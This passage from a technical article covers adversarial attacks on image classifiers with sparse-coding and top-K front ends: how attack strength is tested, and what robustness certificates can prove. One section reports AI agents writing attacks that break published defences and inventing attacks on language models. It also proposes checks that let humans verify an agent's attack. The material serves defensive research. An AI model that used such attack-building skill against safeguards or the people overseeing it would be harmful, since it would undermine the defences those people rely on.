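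The one-shot attacker, who now wants a positive score, uses the clean support and darkens pixel 2 to 0.4. Pixel 2 is still brighter than pixel 3, so the score only reaches −0.4 and the attack fails. Recomputing the support does not help an attacker who starts from the clean picture, because the support has not changed. An attacker who starts from the semi-white-box perturbation also brightens pixel 3 and finds the planted example immediately. About 3% of random points within the budget also succeed, so 100 random guesses would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. The one-shot attack does worse than random guessing here, which Zimmermann and colleagues treat as strong evidence of a poor attack.

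An evaluator can make the planted examples harder to find by training the last layer on more inner points or by moving its decision boundary closer to those examples. If the test is too hard, even an attack strong enough for the real defence can fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack with random guessing.

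The original attacks on two defences passed the test even though the evaluations were flawed. In one evaluation, the attack moved pictures away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one, so it corrected some of the classifier's existing mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because its new classifier is always correct before the attack. For the other defence, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

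An attack can also fail the test and still break the defence, as four of the improved attacks did, including the one that reduced mixup inference's accuracy to 43.9%. Tramèr and colleagues had said that more steps or repetitions would probably lower that figure. A low test score therefore indicates that a stronger attack may exist, but not how far it would reduce accuracy.

### Can the testing be automated?

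Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and one is a random search that does not use gradients. Using different attacks helps, as it did on one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, where the original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, the self-adjusting version left 8.16% and the search for the smallest perturbation left 0.71%.

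Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. They evaluated 13 defences. Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of these, and it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. AutoAttack also could not run directly on many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

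An evaluator can weaken an attack by accident when the defence has a top-K front end. Standard software would differentiate the front end by passing the gradient only through the kept coefficients. AutoAttack's gradient attacks would therefore use the exact projection as their backward pass, which was usually the weakest option on handwritten digits. Only AutoAttack's random search would account for swaps, where a perturbation changes which coefficients are kept.

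This argument applies to a fixed set of attacks, but an AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do this. In July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of a set of simplified exercises but only 37% of defences in their original research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30% respectively.

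An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports how far an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got on the 51 implementations in research code. The agent got 31 running in a usable form, made 22 differentiable, and completed a working one-step attack on 13 and a working iterative attack on 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix. A top-K front end presents this difficulty because the code runs and a gradient exists, but it covers only the current support.

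Those agents used models from 2025, and AI systems have become much better at long programming tasks since. Nobody appears to have published newer scores on the benchmark, so 37% is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. There is also evidence that agents can invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed algorithms that outperformed existing methods of attacking language models.

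The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore still holds for fixed tools but is probably too strong for agents. Agents could already do much of the procedure above, such as running every combination of starting point, backward pass and K′. The binarization test would let a human check the result without relying on the agent's judgement that its attack was good enough.

The benchmark's definition of success is too coarse for this purpose, however. It counts a defence as broken when accuracy under attack is less than half of accuracy without one. By that standard, Bakiskan and colleagues broke their own sparse coding front end, whose accuracy fell from 85.45% to 37.33%, while the adversarially trained network survived with a fall from 79.41% to 43.27%. On the 3-versus-7 SVM, an attack that missed 2% of pictures because their supports moved would seriously understate the error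 rate without changing the verdict. An agent testing such a defence should aim to lower accuracy as far as it can, and report the perturbations so that others can check them.

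## What robustness can be proved when the subspace may move?

A proof of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, so it does not depend on the quality of any attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### The encoder gap

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a result of this kind for a front end that uses a learned dictionary. The dictionary D contains p patterns called atoms, each a vector d_i of length 1. There can be more atoms than pixels, and they need not be at right angles. To describe a picture x, the encoder finds the list of coefficients z that minimises

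½‖x − Dz‖₂² + θ‖z‖₁.

Here Dz is the picture rebuilt from the coefficients, and θ is a penalty on their size. This problem is called the lasso, and its solution usually sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A linear classifier then takes z as its input.

The residual, x − Dz, is the part of the picture that the atoms do not reproduce. At the minimum, an atom's dot product with the residual has size exactly θ if the atom is used and at most θ if it is unused. The number θ − |d_i·(x − Dz)| therefore measures how far an unused atom is from coming into use. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s+1)th smallest of these numbers across all p atoms, so at least p − s atoms have a number of τ_s or more. Sulam and colleagues prove that all of these atoms stay unused if the perturbation's ℓ2 length r is less than τ_s/2.

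The encoder gap resembles the support gap in Proposition 1, since both compare a safety distance with the most the attacker can change. But s can be larger than the number of atoms in use. When it is, the s atoms include some that are close to coming into use, and the proof still holds if these enter or leave the support.

In a top-K front end, the factor of two arises because a kept coefficient can shrink while a dropped one grows. In the lasso, only one quantity moves, because an atom comes into use when its dot product with the residual reaches the fixed level θ. Sulam and colleagues get their factor of two by adding the change in the picture to the change in the rebuilt picture, each at most r. A standard property of the lasso removes the need for this sum: the residual is the closest point to x in the convex set of vectors whose dot products with all atoms are at most θ in size. If two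 pictures are a distance r apart, their residuals are therefore at most r apart. Unused atoms then stay unused whenever r is less than τ_s, which doubles this part of the guarantee.

### From the gap to the classifier's answer

The rest of the proof follows the perturbation through the encoder to the scores:

1. A perturbation of length r changes the rebuilt picture, Dz, by at most r.
2. If r < τ_s/2, the coefficients before and after the attack use atoms from the same set of s. Their difference, v, has at most s nonzero entries.
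3. For every such v, ‖Dv‖₂² is at least (1 − η_s)‖v‖₂². The number η_s, the restricted isometry constant, is zero if the atoms are at right angles and grows as they overlap. The coefficients therefore change by at most r/√(1 − η_s).
4. Let ρ be the correct category's lead over the runner-up, and c the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two categories. The lead shrinks by at most cr/√(1 − η_s).

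The answer therefore cannot change for any r below

min(τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c).

A larger s increases the gap but also increases η_s, so Sulam and colleagues try every s and keep the best result. Computing η_s exactly is generally intractable, but an upper bound is enough for a proof. The simplest bound is s − 1 times the largest overlap between two atoms. In their synthetic dictionary, the largest overlap was 0.054, so √(1 − η_s) is at least 0.49 at s = 15. At s = 20, the bound on η_s exceeds 1 and is useless. They use a tighter bound that sums the actual overlaps.

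The three-pixel picture (1, 0.5, 0.45) with weights (1, 1, 3) shows why it can help to let the support move. If each atom is a single pixel, the lasso shrinks every value by θ and sets those below θ to zero. With θ = 0.48, the coefficients are (0.52, 0.02, 0) and the score is 0.54. A certificate that requires pixel 3 to stay unused relies on the encoder gap, which is only 0.03, so it covers perturbations only up to 0.015. No gap is needed if we allow all three pixels. A perturbation of size r then changes the score by at most r‖w‖₂ = 3.32r, so the score stays positive for perturbations up to 0.16.

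This works because pixel 3 enters with a coefficient of zero, which then grows gradually. In the top-K front end, the same pixel entered at its full value, and the score jumped from 1.4 to about 2.3.

### What the encoder gap certified

Sulam and colleagues tested the certificate on 200 MNIST digits with a dictionary of 256 atoms. They published the certified accuracies only as curves, without numerical values, and described them as comparable to those from randomized smoothing, a method explained below. The encoder gap cannot exceed θ, so the certified radius was at most 0.1 for the model with θ = 0.2 and 0.15 for the model with θ = 0.3. Raising θ would allow larger radii but make the description of each image cruder.

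These radii apply to images of length at most 1, as the theory assumes. A digit with 100 white pixels has length 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so if the experiment scaled digits to length 1, a radius of 0.15 corresponds to 1.5 on the usual scale. Changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a perturbation of length 28ε, so the certificate would then cover changes of at most 0.054 per pixel, about half the budget in Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' 3-versus-7 experiment.

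They also bound how much worse the robust loss can be on new pictures than on the training set. Ignoring logarithms, the main term is the largest possible loss times √((N + 1)p/m), where m is the number of training pictures. For 784 pixels, 256 atoms and 60,000 digits, the square root is 1.8, so the main term exceeds the largest possible loss and the bound is uninformative. The certificate for an individual picture does not have this problem.

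### A certificate for a top-K front end

The lasso proof does not apply to a top-K front end, where a swap can make the score jump. For a linear classifier, we can still bound the damage from swaps directly. The argument below is not from the papers discussed here and uses only the definition of the front end.

Suppose the clean score is positive. Coefficient c_k contributes (ψ_k·w)c_k to the score whenever the front end keeps it. The attacker can change c_k by at most ε‖ψ_k‖₁, so the contribution is never less than

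(ψ_k·w)c_k − ε|ψ_k·w|‖ψ_k‖₁.

We add up these minimum contributions for the coefficients that are certain to stay in the support. We then fill the remaining places with the lowest minimum contributions among the coefficients that might be in it. If the total is positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer, even if it changes the support.

With weights (1, 1, 3) and a budget of 0.1, pixel 1 of the three-pixel picture contributes at least 0.9. The other place goes to either pixel 2, which contributes at least 0.4, or pixel 3, which contributes at least 1.05, so the score is at least 1.3. If the third weight is −3, the lower bound is −0.75. An attack can reach both bounds exactly.

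The model picture with coefficients 8, 8/2, 8/3 and so on is a harder case. At K = 16 and ε = 0.1, with single-pixel basis vectors, 11 of its coefficients are certain to stay in the support and 15 others compete for the remaining five places. Suppose all weights have size 1 and every coefficient initially kept raises the score. The score is then 27.0, and the bound guarantees that it stays above 20 even if every coefficient that might enter the support lowers it.

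The bound is looser when basis vectors overlap, because it treats each coefficient as if the attacker could change it independently. It also applies only to linear classifiers.

### Recovering the clean coefficients

Another approach is to prove that the front end recovers approximately the same coefficients with or without an attack. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, did this for their cosine-transform defence, assuming that the attacker changes at most t pixels. Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, estimates the picture and the perturbation together by repeating two steps:

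1. Subtract the current estimate of the perturbation from the attacked picture, transform the result and keep the k largest coefficients.
2. Rebuild a picture from these coefficients, subtract it from the attacked picture and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the perturbation.

Their theorem requires an orthonormal transform whose entries are all at most some constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of pixels. After enough rounds, the ℓ2 error in the k recovered coefficients is at most of order √(kt/n) times the length of the tail (the clean picture's other coefficients). The size of the attacker's changes affects only the number of rounds. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, point out that the proof assumes t is at most of order n/k, a condition the published statement omits.

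The method works because a picture built from a few spread-out waves cannot be concentrated on a few pixels, so the algorithm can tell it apart from a perturbation that is. Bafna and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee good recovery when the attacker may instead change every pixel slightly. Such a perturbation can look like part of a legitimate picture.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook give explicit constants and extend the results to other norms. In the table, c/n is an upper bound on the squared entries of the transform, and δ = √(ckt/n). Basis pursuit finds the coefficients with the smallest ℓ1 norm that are consistent with the attacked picture. The Dantzig selector does the same with limits on individual coefficients and pixels.

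| Limit on the attack | Method | Conditions | ℓ2 error in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| t pixels | Iterative hard thresholding | √27 δ < 1 | At most √3·√(1 + 2δ)/(1 − √27 δ) times the tail, after enough rounds |
| t pixels | Basis pursuit | δ + √((k + t)·c·max(k, t)/n) < 1 | A multiple of the tail |
| ℓ2 length η | Basis pursuit | Exactly k-sparse picture | At most 6η |
| η₁ per pixel and η₂ per coefficient | Modified Dantzig selector | Exactly k-sparse picture | At most 6√k η₂ |

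The conditions are hard to meet with real pictures. In their experiments, Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients of each 784-pixel digit and allowed the attacker to change up to 55 pixels. If the attacker changes one pixel, √27 δ is 1.17 even for c = 1, the smallest possible value, so the explicit guarantee for their algorithm doesn't cover a single changed pixel.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 125 by 125 pixels and kept 275 coefficients per colour channel to meet the condition for a one-pixel attack. With c = 2, the value for a one-dimensional cosine transform, √27 δ is 0.975, and the bound allows an error of up to 81 times the length of the tail. A tail with 1% of the photograph's energy has 10% of the photograph's length, so the permitted error is eight times the length of the photograph. A tighter version of the bound reduces this to three times. With a two-dimensional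 transform, c is about 4 and the condition fails.

Actual errors were much smaller than the bound. In tests that added random noise to at most three pixels of a digit and recovered four coefficients, the error averaged 0.19. The bound averaged about 10, roughly the norm of a whole digit image.

The guarantees for the other norms are weaker still. An orthonormal transform preserves length, so an attacked picture has an error of at most η before any recovery. The guarantee after recovery is 6η, which is six times that bound.

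Something similar happens when the attack is limited in how much it can change each pixel. A sign attack has length ε√n and must change at least one coefficient by ε or more, so the guarantee for the Dantzig selector is never better than 6ε√k. For a digit, this bound is smaller than the perturbation only if k is at most 21, but Dhaliwal and Hambrook used 40. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, limit the change to each frequency coefficient instead. Their error bound also grows with √n, as the length of the perturbation does.

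### A close reconstruction can still get the wrong answer

Even a tight recovery bound can't guarantee the classifier's answer unless we also know how sensitive the classifier is. For a linear classifier, a reconstruction error of length Δ can change the score by as much as ‖w‖₂Δ. If ‖w‖₂ is 2 and Δ is 0.3, the score can change by up to 0.6, so a picture with a score of 0.7 is safe but one with a score of 0.5 may not be. For a deep network, we need a bound on how fast its scores can change anywhere within a distance Δ of the clean reconstruction. The recovery theorems don't provide one, but the encoder-gap certificate includes the classifier's sensitivity through c and its lead through ρ.

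Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may exist within the recovery error. They suggest starting the algorithm from random values so that an attacker cannot predict which reconstruction it will produce. The random start helps only if adversarial examples are rare within that error, which they assume without proof. Tramèr and colleagues therefore did not contradict the theorem when they broke the defence.

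Dhaliwal and Hambrook report that a one-pixel attack cut accuracy on the enlarged photographs from 77.4% to 0%, and that recovery restored it to 71.8%. They made the perturbations for the network alone, so the 71.8% doesn't measure accuracy under an adaptive attack. It isn't certified accuracy either.

### Smoothing behind a projection

Randomized smoothing gets around the problem of sensitivity by changing the classifier. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

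(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 1.28σ. The proof works for any classifier because moving the centre of the noise by a small distance can change the probability of any outcome only so much. In practice, the evaluator estimates the probabilities from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

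*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) projects the image onto a fixed PCA subspace and adds noise only there. If the smoothed classifier has a certified radius R in the subspace, no perturbation e with ‖Pe‖₂ ≤ R can change its prediction, where P is the projection onto the subspace. The part of e outside the subspace can be any size.

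On CIFAR-10, the projection kept 450 of 3,072 directions. Accuracy without an attack was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing, and the median volume of the certified region was about 10¹²⁰² times as large. In 3,072 dimensions, this is equivalent to stretching it by a factor of about 2.5 in every direction. The larger region is not much help against the usual ℓ2 attacker, who can use the whole budget inside the subspace, where the radii were similar to those from ordinary smoothing. The projection does rule out attacks in the discarded directions. On an unprotected network, attacks restricted to low-variance directions needed about four times the per-pixel budget to succeed as often as ordinary PGD.

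In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) use a projection to increase the certified radius. Most of a picture's energy lies in the subspace but most of the noise does not, so they can add stronger noise without hiding the picture. With 200 directions per colour channel, they certified at least 35% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and classified about 65% of clean pictures correctly. An earlier smoothing method without the projection had about 50% clean accuracy at the same certified accuracy.

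Awasthi and colleagues also convert ℓ2 guarantees into ℓ∞ ones. They divide the ℓ2 radius by the largest possible ℓ2 length of Pe, where P is the projection and e is a perturbation with no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. For a projection onto r dimensions out of n, this divisor lies between √r and √n, and it is smaller when the subspace contains only localised vectors. Computing it exactly is hard, but they developed a fast algorithm for an upper bound, which is enough for a valid certificate. Their projection had a bound of 30.2, compared with 55.4 for no projection, so the same ℓ2 radius gives an ℓ∞ radius 1.8 times as large. But their ℓ∞ results limit the change to each cosine coefficient, so we can't compare them with per-pixel budgets.

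Both methods use a fixed subspace. If a classifier has a top-K front end, we could smooth it by adding the noise before the front end and treating the front end and classifier as a single classifier. The proof would hold however the support moved. But we could no longer justify dividing by the smaller number, because a perturbation outside the current subspace could change the support.

For a digit and a fixed subspace of 16 dimensions, the divisor is between 4 and 28, so covering a budget of 0.1 per pixel requires an ℓ2 radius between 0.4 and 2.8. With a top-K front end, the standard conversion requires 2.8. If the top answer has probability 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01, certifying that radius takes noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, which is more than the range from black to white. A radius of 0.4 would need a standard deviation of only 0.17.

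There is little evidence on how far certified accuracy falls below accuracy under attack for these defences. Sulam and colleagues ran PGD and computed certificates for the same model, but only on synthetic data. PGD changed no answers within the certified radius, and they describe the bound as somewhat loose. For photographs, we can compare results from different networks. Bakiskan and colleagues' sparse coding front end had 60.47% accuracy under a gradient attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6, but no certificate. Awasthi and colleagues' network has at least 35% certified accuracy at that budget, assuming a pixel scale from 0 to 1, because a picture certified at a radius of 1.0 is also certified at 0.6.
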